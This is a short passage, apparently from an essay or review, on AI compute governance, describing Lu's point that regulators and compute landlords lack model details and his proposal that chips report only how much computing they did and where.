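Lu admits that this legal safety has a drawback for regulators, because the facts that are easiest to obtain are not always those most closely connected to the danger. The problem is worse with landlords, whose records contain nothing about the model. One solution may be Lu's suggestion that chips measure how much computing they have done and where, and report only that. A regulator would then get a better estimate of a training run without anyone opening the customer's files.
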